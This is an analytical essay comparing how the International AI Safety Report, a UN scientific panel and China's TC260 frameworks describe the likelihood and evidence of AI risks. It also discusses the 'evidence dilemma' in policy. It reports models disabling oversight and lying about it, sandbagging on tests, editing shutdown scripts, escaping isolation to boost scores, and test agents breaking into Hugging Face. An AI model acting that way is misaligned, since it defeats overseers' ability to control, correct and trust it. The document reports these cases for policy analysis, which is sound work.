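Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios "plausible" and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely. They use "plausible" much as Sherman Kent used "possible", without giving odds. Officials can still check whether a policy would work in each scenario, but nothing in the Report supports giving each one a 25% chance or assuming that the truth lies in the middle.

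The chapter could have connected the pilot study's 8% and 20% figures to the fourth scenario, since they concern something close to it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The 2026 International AI Safety Report opens its chapter on risks by cautioning that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". Readers therefore have to look in the individual sections for any indication of how likely each risk is.

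The section on biological and chemical weapons gives no probability that AI will help someone carry out an attack. Its central hedge is that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices make such weapons. This phrase describes the outcome of company tests and tells readers little more than that the probability isn't zero. The International AI Safety Report itself finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the overall risk.

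Severity gets even less attention. The glossary mentions a potential for "mass harm", but the section doesn't estimate deaths or distinguish a chemical attack in one building from an epidemic. An official weighing this risk against fraud or job losses would need that information, even if it perhaps seemed too obvious to spell out.

The section handles the evidence much better. The most striking measurement is that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This tests knowledge, but an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work by hand. Uplift studies come closer to testing whether AI would help an attacker, because they compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, and most of the effects were too small to be statistically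 significant. A more recent company study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks used as proxies for acquiring a biological weapon.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why these results are inconclusive. The earlier studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested soon became outdated. Researchers also can't directly test whether AI helps people make these weapons, because doing so could break national security laws or the treaties that ban them, and publishing the results might help an attacker. They test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep much of the other relevant data secret. Nobody knows whether the tests overstate or understate the risk.

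One survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These figures measure how exposed the tools are to misuse, but not how often anyone misuses them.

An IPCC author would probably call this limited evidence with low or medium agreement. The Report conveys much the same in several pages of prose. A biosecurity specialist will learn more from those pages than from a two-word rating, but a minister will find it hard to compare them with the section on the next risk.

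### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its section on this risk states severity clearly and separately from likelihood, describing a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction.

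The report is vague about how likely the scenarios are. Some experts find them "implausible", while others consider them likely enough to deserve attention because they would be so severe. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 1%, since even a 1% chance of human extinction deserves attention.

According to the International AI Safety Report, loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Suppose one expert gives each condition a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, and another gives each 20%. The first would put the chance of all three at 0.9³, or about 73%, and the second at 0.2³, or less than 1%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how experts can disagree widely about the overall probability without holding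 extreme views on any one condition. The report traces experts' disagreement about loss of control to these three conditions and gives no probability for any of them.

The kind of evidence varies by condition:

- **Capabilities.** Tests up to December 2025 found that agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, which an AI system would need in order to copy itself.
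- **Harmful tendencies.** The evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.
- **Opportunity.** This depends on the access and permissions that people give to AI systems. Competition may push companies to give more, but no laboratory test can measure that.

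The report's firmest claim is that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The 2024 and 2025 editions attributed this to a broad consensus, while the 2026 summary states it without attribution. The same summary warns that models increasingly recognise tests, which weakens some of the evidence for the claim. This doesn't refute the claim, because agents also failed at long tasks that their developers badly wanted them to complete, and hidden ability is a poor explanation for those failures. To give the claim a confidence rating, the writers would have had to weigh it against the warning.

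The claim also dates quickly. The "current" systems it describes are from before December 2025, so they are at least a year old for a reader in December 2026. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle kept doubling every seven months, it more than tripled over that year.

### Criticism and replies

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the Report's January 2025 edition from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems, including the people and organisations in them. It finds the edition's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, but objects that the treatment of risk reduction is mainly technical and argues that a reliable AI system is not necessarily safe. A model might do exactly what its developers intended and still cause harm in a hospital whose staff trust it too much. If the critique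 is right, the Report locates some of the uncertainty in the wrong place, because better tests of models would leave researchers just as unsure about what happens in the hospital.

Bengio had conceded part of this in the 2025 edition, which acknowledged its technical focus and had a section on societal challenges. The 2026 edition goes further, though not as an explicit reply. Its glossary defines reliability and safety separately, and it lists system safety analysis among its methods for assessing risk. Only one of the four groups of challenges it describes for policymakers concerns gaps in science. The other three are information that companies keep to themselves, market failures and weak institutions. The evidence on these is often thin as well, and Bengio and colleagues admit that they know little about which measures make societies more resilient.

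Another weakness is that the Report contrasts "some experts" with "others" without indicating how many hold each view. The split could be even or 95 to 5, and readers can't tell whether the people who have studied the question most are mainly on one side. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio defended the general approach, arguing that "dissecting these differences" helps policymakers and stimulates research. The interim report did this by tracing disagreement about severe risks to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, how society would respond and whether that response would work. This explanation is more useful than a count of the panel's opinions, especially since governments nominated the panel and it was not meant to be a representative sample of researchers.

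More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Each could have given a private estimate for a few well-defined questions, and the report could have published the spread of estimates alongside its text. Its conclusion instead reports "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, without explaining how this was measured.

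## The evidence dilemma and the case for acting before proof

Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risks even though the International AI Safety Report rarely states how likely they are. Bengio and colleagues warn of an evidence dilemma in which acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

The argument has four premises:

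1. The capabilities of AI systems change quickly.
2. Evidence about their risks comes slowly.
3. Rules that governments make before they have the evidence may be useless or harmful.
4. Rules that they make afterwards may come too late to prevent the harm.

The dilemma exists only if all four conditions hold. Governments could safely wait for evidence if it kept pace with capabilities, and they could regulate every suspected risk immediately if early rules always worked and had no drawbacks.

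### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea predates modern AI: David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, city planners can decide where cars may go before suburbs are built around them, but they have little idea then what traffic will be like in fifty years.

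Collingridge was mainly concerned that controlling a technology becomes more expensive over time. The Report focuses more on the harm people may suffer while governments wait. For AI, the two problems can occur together. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them, so control may become impossible, not just expensive.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. The Report isn't allowed to give such advice, but whether a government should adopt an early rule depends heavily on whether it can correct that rule later.

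### How well the premises hold

The evidence that AI capabilities are changing fast is strong. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its July preliminary report that the best score on the main part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On CyberGym, where an AI agent has to reproduce known security flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Such scores can overstate how useful a system is in practice, but the premise only requires that capabilities change faster than governments can make rules, and a major law usually takes years.

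Evidence about AI sometimes comes quickly. The panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced AI models to find them. Anyone following the project could see within weeks that the models had become good at finding bugs. Evidence about jobs is much harder to interpret. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel attributes this difference to institutions, which can change the effects of the same technology. If so, even good data from one country may not settle the question for another.

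Some of the delay is also avoidable. The panel says that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The results developers have not shared already exist, so a disclosure rule could make them available much sooner than new research could produce evidence.

The premise about early rules has the least evidence behind it. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary commitments, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Nobody can therefore say how often early AI rules fail. Supporters of regulating now can't show that their measures work, nor can those who want to wait show that early measures usually do damage.

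Late rules can miss the harm, and this matters much more for some risks than for others. A government that requires labels on AI-generated videos two years late can still prevent most of the deception that would have followed, but it can't do the same for a dangerous model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Sudden disasters are also hard, because a clean record before the first one is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

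The dilemma is most severe for harms that are sudden or irreversible and hard to study in advance, such as biological attacks and loss of control. It is much less severe for fraud, where victims already exist and a government can adjust its rules as it learns.

### A worked example

A simple model shows what a government needs to know to choose between acting and waiting. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real AI risk. Suppose a protective measure costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real, there is a probability q that convincing evidence arrives early enough for the government to pay C and still prevent the loss.

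Acting now costs C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting can turn out in three ways:

- The danger isn't real (probability 1 − p), and waiting costs nothing.
- The danger is real and the evidence arrives in time (probability pq), so the government pays C.
- The danger is real and the evidence arrives too late (probability p(1 − q)), so society loses L.

The expected cost of waiting is pqC + p(1 − q)L. Acting now is cheaper if C is less than this, which means that

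L/C > (1 − pq) / (p(1 − q))

The table shows how many times larger than the cost of the measure the loss has to be before acting now is cheaper.

| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Evidence never in time (q = 0) | Even chance (q = 0.5) | Evidence usually in time (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 199 | 991 |
| 5% | 20 | 39 | 191 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 91 |

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and there is an even chance that the evidence will arrive in time. If the danger has a 1% chance of being real, acting now is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $199 billion. That threshold falls to $39 billion at a 5% chance and $19 billion at 10%.

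An official who knows only the severity may therefore be unable to decide. If the loss would be $50 billion and there is an even chance of timely evidence, the break-even probability is about 3.9%. The official should wait if the danger has a 1% chance of being real and act if it has a 10% chance, but a document that calls the harm "severe" doesn't help the official judge which probability is closer to the truth.

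Confidence also matters, because when evidence is weak, a study may be worth paying for before the government decides. If the government can't wait for a study and considers 1% and 10% equally plausible, it should use the average, 5.5%, and act. It also needs an estimate of q, and the Report's passages on evidence gaps offer little help with that.

For very large losses, the official needs only a rough idea of the likelihood. If the loss were $1 trillion, acting now would be cheaper for every combination in the table. But the official still can't ignore likelihood altogether. If a danger had a one-in-a-million chance of being real and an even chance of timely evidence, the loss would have to be about two million times the cost of the measure for acting now to be cheaper.

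The model assumes that the early measure works, but the Report warns that it may not. Suppose the measure has only a 50% chance of working and nobody can change it once it is in place. If the chance of timely evidence is also 50%, waiting is always better, however large the loss, because either choice leaves a 50% chance of suffering the loss if the danger is real, and acting now costs more. If the government can instead replace a failed measure when the evidence arrives, for the same cost again, acting now can still be worthwhile. For a danger with a 5% chance of being real, the loss would have to be more than 79 times the cost of the measure, compared with 39 times if the measure were certain to work. This supports Collingridge's advice that a doubtful early rule can be worth trying if the government can correct it, but may not be otherwise.

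### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the debate about AI regulation concerns how strong the evidence of harm must be before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want a high standard. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should make new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) takes a more moderate view, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter measures.

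Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They also reject the precautionary principle and argue that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

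If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can assign a value to p in the worked example for the most severe risks. They are certainly right that a figure such as 5% would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But a government that declines to act is still making a judgement about likelihood. Suppose it rejects a $1 billion measure against a $39 billion loss, when there is an even chance that evidence will arrive in time. That makes sense on cost grounds only if the danger has less than a 5% chance of being real. The government may have good reasons to think so, and it can state them for others to examine.

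Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some harms. Companies publish selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and companies that regulation would affect carry out much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

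Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that helped the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not how often such demands are mistaken, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. They also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* didn't disclose the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to companies. It should have disclosed them, although they don't make its argument wrong.

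*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, having independent experts assess risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents.

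The worked example supports them. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real, the loss would be $30 billion and the protective measure costs $1 billion. With a 50% chance of timely evidence, the government should wait, because the loss is 30 times the cost, below the threshold of 39. The expected cost of waiting is $775 million. If a rule on reporting incidents raised the chance of timely evidence to 80%, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $340 million. The reporting rule is therefore worth up to $435 million, even though the protective measure isn't yet worth taking.

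Casper and colleagues also checked how many of their 15 goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

Brazil, Canada and South Korea also had large gaps. The details are now out of date, but they suggest that how a country's documents describe uncertainty can be a poor guide to its policy. Britain commissioned the Report, which has many pages on evidence gaps, but at that time it had fewer rules that would help fill them than China did.

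Some opponents say that the 15 goals would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that any later rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Their second answer is convincing, but the first leaves the burden on small companies unclear, and they don't estimate what compliance would cost. Process rules are also limited against the most severe risks, because if a disaster comes without warning, an incident report can only describe it afterwards.

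The two camps are closer than the argument suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the proposals give regulators no particular role. Governments can also obtain evidence without banning anything by giving legal protection to outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. For incident reporting, governments need to define who must report, what counts as an incident and who must be told.

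Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears, as some do in budget and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a model will ever pass a danger threshold can still agree on what should happen if one does. Some protective measures are worthwhile even if the AI danger never materialises, such as better security for hospital computers, which also keeps out human attackers.

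People on both sides of this dispute worked on the 2026 Report. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor belong to its writing group, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. That may help explain why the report is so even-handed about the drawbacks of acting early and of waiting.

### The UN panel's version

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also uses the term "evidence dilemma", citing the 2026 Report. Bengio leads both projects, so the Panel's use of it is not independent support for the idea.

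The panel's wording also leans further towards action. Its executive summary warns that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, "it might be too late" to use it. When the summary states the dilemma, it omits the risk that early rules will be ineffective. A later chapter partly makes up for this by saying that the alternative to waiting is to decide with "insufficient scientific grounding". The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends tougher tests, research into how models work internally and monitoring after release.

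The report's public presentation also warned against delay. The UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the central warning as the failure of current safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, repeats the panel's account of the evidence problem without adding objections. It also quotes Secretary-General António Guterres, who said that "the cost of waiting is rising". UN News (2026) reports that he told governments at the launch "do not wait". His call to act is a political judgement. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its report does not show that acting now is the better choice for every risk.

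Like the Report, the panel defines no scale for likelihood or confidence. It lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including effects on the labour market, the misuse of biology and chemistry, and the effectiveness of governance, but doesn't indicate how low its confidence is in each. The panel also writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The second phrase gives no starting level for the risk, so readers can't tell whether it might triple from one in a million, which would still leave it tiny, or from 10%, which would be an emergency.

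Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese, and two are from the United States. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Members serve in a personal capacity and affirm broad agreement with the findings, but don't have to endorse every point. As with the Report, Wang and Song's participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it does show that Chinese scientists will sign a text that warns against waiting too long.

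### Readings at Fudan University

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have commented on both international reports. The university's centre for global AI governance (CGAIG) reviewed the UN panel's text five days after publication. CGAIG's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the list of evidence gaps as showing a responsible scientific attitude. It summarises the panel's message as a warning against both waiting until problems are fully exposed and acting hastily without common evidence. The second warning is much closer to the Report's version of the dilemma than to the panel's executive summary. The review also argues that companies' assessments of their own systems are far from enough, and it asks for independent evaluations and a unified channel for reporting incidents, much as Casper and colleagues do.

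The centre had already responded to the Report in February. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026) present the Report as a study of governance "in the Balance Between Risks and Opportunities" and ask whether the world has become safer over the past year. The Report mentions AI's benefits but concentrates on its risks, so Liu and Yuan emphasise balance more than it does.

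Yao and colleagues (2026) address the timing problem directly in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a longer survey of global AI governance trends from the same centre, and refer to Collingridge by name. They describe governance as lagging behind technology, and technology as hard to reverse once society depends on it. They write that the question of when to intervene remains unsettled, and that nobody can check afterwards whether a government struck the right balance between development and safety.

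Yao and colleagues' main example is artificial general intelligence, which researchers don't agree on how to define or test for. Governments might therefore miss its arrival and fail to prepare, or wrongly believe it has arrived and tighten their rules unnecessarily. This differs from the Report's explanation, in which the evidence exists in principle but takes time to collect. If Yao and colleagues are right, more data won't solve the problem until people agree on what they are looking for. In the worked example, q would then stay low however much a government spent on research.

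Yao and colleagues use the 2026 Report mainly as a source on AI agents. They repeat its figures on the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and its warning that autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. They then discuss a future system with general abilities that improves itself, and say that people may (可能) be unable to understand or control it. They give no probability to show whether 可能 means "possible" or "likely" here.

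They do propose a way to act without one. Countries should agree on firm red lines for "intolerable" risks, such as a systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems, and regulate lesser risks flexibly. This approach sorts risks by severity, not likelihood. Based on the worked example, that is reasonable when the possible loss is enormous and the measure is cheap, but it is a poor guide when the measure is expensive, because the government then has to know whether the danger is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

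### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, weeks after the UN panel's text appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Five months earlier, the 2026 Report had found that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control.

The break-in doesn't strictly contradict that finding, because one intrusion during a test falls well short of the Report's definition of loss of control. But an official who read the finding in February could easily have concluded that AI agents wouldn't attack another company's systems during a test any time soon, and would have been wrong by the summer. The UN panel's executive summary gave an example of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but placed it "in laboratory settings". Within weeks there was a serious case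 of agents causing trouble outside the laboratory.

Officials should therefore expect that a statement about what "current" AI systems can't do will hold for months rather than years. Even the Report's updates between editions can only describe systems that the writers have had time to study.

The incident also suggests that evidence does not always come slowly. A controlled study of whether agents would break into an outside company might have taken a year to design and approve, but the break-in showed at once that they would. Such an incident can provide timely evidence if it does far less harm than the disaster people fear and governments learn of it soon enough to act. Unless the law requires a report, governments depend on the company that ran the test to tell them.

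## How China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks list and grade risks

Most of the Framework consists of a long list of risks, each described in a few lines, followed by chapters of countermeasures. Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, TC260 described a very similar case in a short box in Framework 3.0, without naming either company. The first edition had no such boxes.

### How an entry is built

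TC260 listed 26 risks in the first edition, 13 from the technology and 13 from its use. Most entries name a risk, explain its mechanism and describe the harm in hedged terms. In the entry on adversarial attack, for example, attackers craft inputs that mislead a model into producing wrong outputs, "potentially leading to operational failures". The countermeasures are in the next chapter, under which developers should adopt secure development standards and make their models more robust.

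A table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches each risk to countermeasures, largely regardless of how severe the harm is. It lists the same two technical countermeasures for AI that helps with gambling or drug crime as for AI that helps with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In both cases, developers should remove features that people might abuse and trace what customers use a system for. The entry on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" describes a system that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Its only technical countermeasure is emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. These controls would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

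The second edition added a third category for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy use. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it. The weapons entry now explained how the harm could come about: extremists and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of the countermeasures was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training data, which the first edition had already recommended in almost the same words. That doesn't address the new mechanism, because a model can look up a document that wasn't in its training data.

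Version 2.0 proposed a better-matched countermeasure for loss of control, "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. For open-source models, whose flaws can spread to whatever other developers build on them, the proposed countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The International AI Safety Report would describe the need for better assessment as an evidence gap, but TC260 wrote it as an instruction, so a reader who looks only for statements such as "researchers do not know" will miss the gap.

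Chinese and foreign commentators saw 2.0 as more practical than the first edition. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a shift from a static list of risks to a method that covers the whole life cycle of a system. Geopolitechs compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. These descriptions fit the safety guidelines, which tell companies what to do at each stage from research to daily use, but they fit the risks less well, since those are still presented as a list.

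The third edition of TC260's framework lists 17 inherent risks, up from 13. Four of them cover agents, and another four cover "embodied" AI, such as robots. In a television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called this edition a benchmark, explained the change by saying that agents act online but their actions now affect the physical world.

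Framework 3.0 states some risks without 可能 ("may"). It says that hallucination, in which a model makes things up, "exists" (存在). A model that departs from expected behaviour "may" (可能) break rules, and AI that escapes human control "may even" (甚至可能) appear. A Chinese reader would probably take these phrases as running from more to less certain. But the Framework has no glossary defining them, so they are no more calibrated than the Report's "likely".

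Translation can also change how certain an entry seems. The official English version of 1.0 says that certain countries "may use" coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. The Chinese text of 3.0 says that they do, without 可能 ("may"). The translator of 1.0 may have added the hedge, in which case an English reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the claim had become more certain.

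### Weapons knowledge and unexpected behaviour

The Framework and the Report differ in how they answer the four questions about likelihood, severity, confidence and evidence for the same risks. The table uses the weapons entries from the first two editions of the Framework, the 3.0 entry on models that depart from expected behaviour, and the 2026 edition of the Report.

| | Weapons: Framework | Weapons: Report | Unexpected behaviour: Framework | Unexpected behaviour: Report |
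|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Can" and "may" | No figure; developers "could not exclude" that models would help novices | 可能 only | No figure; models recognise tests more often than before |
| Severity | "Serious risks" to national, economic and public health security | "Mass harm", with no estimate | Safeguards fail and people can't intervene; no scale | Dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release |
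| Confidence | Not stated | No rating, but "substantial uncertainty" and the reasons for it | Not stated | No rating, but the limits of laboratory evidence |
| Evidence | A mechanism, with no studies | Tests and uplift studies, with references | Unnamed industry reports | Laboratory experiments, with references |

Neither document gives the likelihood of either risk, and both are vague about severity. The clear difference, shown in the last two rows, is that the Report explains why the evidence on biological weapons is weak and cites the studies, while the Framework does neither.

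The Framework is not always the more cautious of the two. In May 2024, the Report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed a biological weapons risk. Four months later, the Framework's example of the harm AI can do was "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make and use weapons of mass destruction. "Can" could refer to the chatbots of 2024 or to some future system. If it referred to the chatbots, the Framework made a stronger claim than the Report with less evidence.

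On 15 September 2026, the day after Framework 3.0 came out, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons (Yicai, *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？*, 2026). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China takes all kinds of AI risk very seriously and referred to the new Framework, but gave no assessment of this one. Most foreign ministries would probably have answered similarly, but the Framework does not give the likelihood of such an attack either.

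The entry on unexpected behaviour also leaves unclear what counts as losing control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The ordinary word, 失控, can mean either that a machine stops working as the rules or its users intend, or that people lose the ability to steer it.

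If a model disables its shutdown script and an engineer then unplugs the computer, the model has broken its rules, but people never lost the ability to stop it. The Report's definition is much narrower than either Chinese sense because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Experts who agree on the facts could therefore call loss of control common or unheard of, depending on the definition they use. TC260 partly avoids this confusion by listing models that break rules under inherent risks, and AI that escapes human control under wider risks to society.

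### The five grades

The first edition introduced the idea of grading but gave little detail. It proposed classifying AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to their level of risk. It also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold", but gave no figure. *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle* (2024), a Chinese law paper, judged that China had the beginnings of a concept but had not yet designed any rules, and recommended learning from the European Union.

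The second edition introduced five levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three factors determine the level. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Factor | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk | What the factor mainly measures |
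|---|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Recommending films | Prescribing drugs | How bad a failure would be |
| Level of intelligence | Suggests an answer to a person | Acts without waiting for approval | How much the system can do before anyone stops it |
| Scale of application | One clinic | A thousand hospitals | How many people a failure could reach |

Together, the three criteria describe exposure and consequence, meaning how many people could suffer harm and how badly, but none of them is a probability. The level of intelligence may indirectly reflect likelihood, since a system that acts alone has more chances to go wrong, but a more capable system may also make fewer mistakes.

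Take an AI system that helps doctors to prescribe drugs. In its first form it suggests doses in a single clinic, and a doctor checks each one. The scenario is serious, but the system has little autonomy and few patients, so an official might reasonably call the risk moderate. In its second form it places the orders itself in a thousand hospitals, each with a thousand prescriptions a day. The scenario hasn't changed, but the other two factors have risen sharply, and the official might now call the risk major. (These grades are guesses, because the three factors don't come with a formula for combining them.)

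Suppose two companies sell the second form. One system makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 prescriptions, and the other in 1 of every 1,000,000. If each handles a million prescriptions a day, one makes 100 dangerous errors a day and the other makes one. Both would get the same grade because they have the same use, autonomy and scale, even though one does a hundred times as much harm.

The grade is still useful if regulators treat it as a first sorting. They can find out what a system is for and how many hospitals have bought it before anyone has measured its error rate. A high grade can then trigger the tests that measure it. The first edition suggested this approach when it tied testing to risk levels. In a longer version of the interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen similarly says that safety requirements should go up when developers or regulators find a higher risk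 and down when they find a lower one. On this reading, likelihood enters the system only after grading.

The method works much less well for deliberate misuse. If a model runs on only fifty computers, its tiny scale of application would lower its grade, even though a single user planning a biological attack could cause a catastrophe. The three factors describe a product in use rather than a general danger such as the spread of weapons knowledge, so the entries in the risk list have no grades of their own. An official therefore can't use the five levels to decide whether the government should worry more about weapons knowledge or about biased hiring software.

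Sheehan and Singer raise the same difficulty when they ask how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They look for the answer in China's binding AI rules, which have focused mainly on politically sensitive content. They also call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters expected regulators in each sector to adapt it, so a "major" risk may come to mean different things in finance and medicine.

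Version 3.0 includes the grading rule among its opening principles. TC260 keeps the same three factors and adds that each grade should have matching countermeasures. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also presents this matching as one of the new edition's main points. The list of factors ends with 等, which usually means "and so on", so a regulator could add likelihood without contradicting the text. Appendix 1 is still called "grading principles" and takes up three pages in Chinese. The appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine, which suggests that agents had worried TC260 most over the previous year.

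The details are supposed to come from the risk-grading standard that TC260 set out to draft after the second edition. SESEC gives its working title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*, which suggests that the grades will apply to products and services, not to dangers in general. To be useful, the standard would have to settle how the three factors combine and whether a company with good test results can get a lower grade. Allowing lower grades for good results would add likelihood to the grading.

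This scale is easy to confuse with one in a guide that Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published in June 2026. The guide grades AI assistants from L1 to L5. According to Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), these levels rate an assistant's protections, from basic safeguards at L1 to the ability to resist advanced and persistent attackers at L5. The scale therefore runs opposite to TC260's, where the top level is the most dangerous. Assessors check documents and settings and try to break into the system, which gives some evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed, but not of how likely anyone is to attempt one.

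### Evidence boxes and new warnings in 3.0

The first box in Framework 3.0 accompanies the entry on unexpected behaviour. It describes models that perform worse on purpose when they notice a test, and models that changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task after users told them to shut down. Other models broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and then intruded into real systems outside. Framework 3.0 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust.

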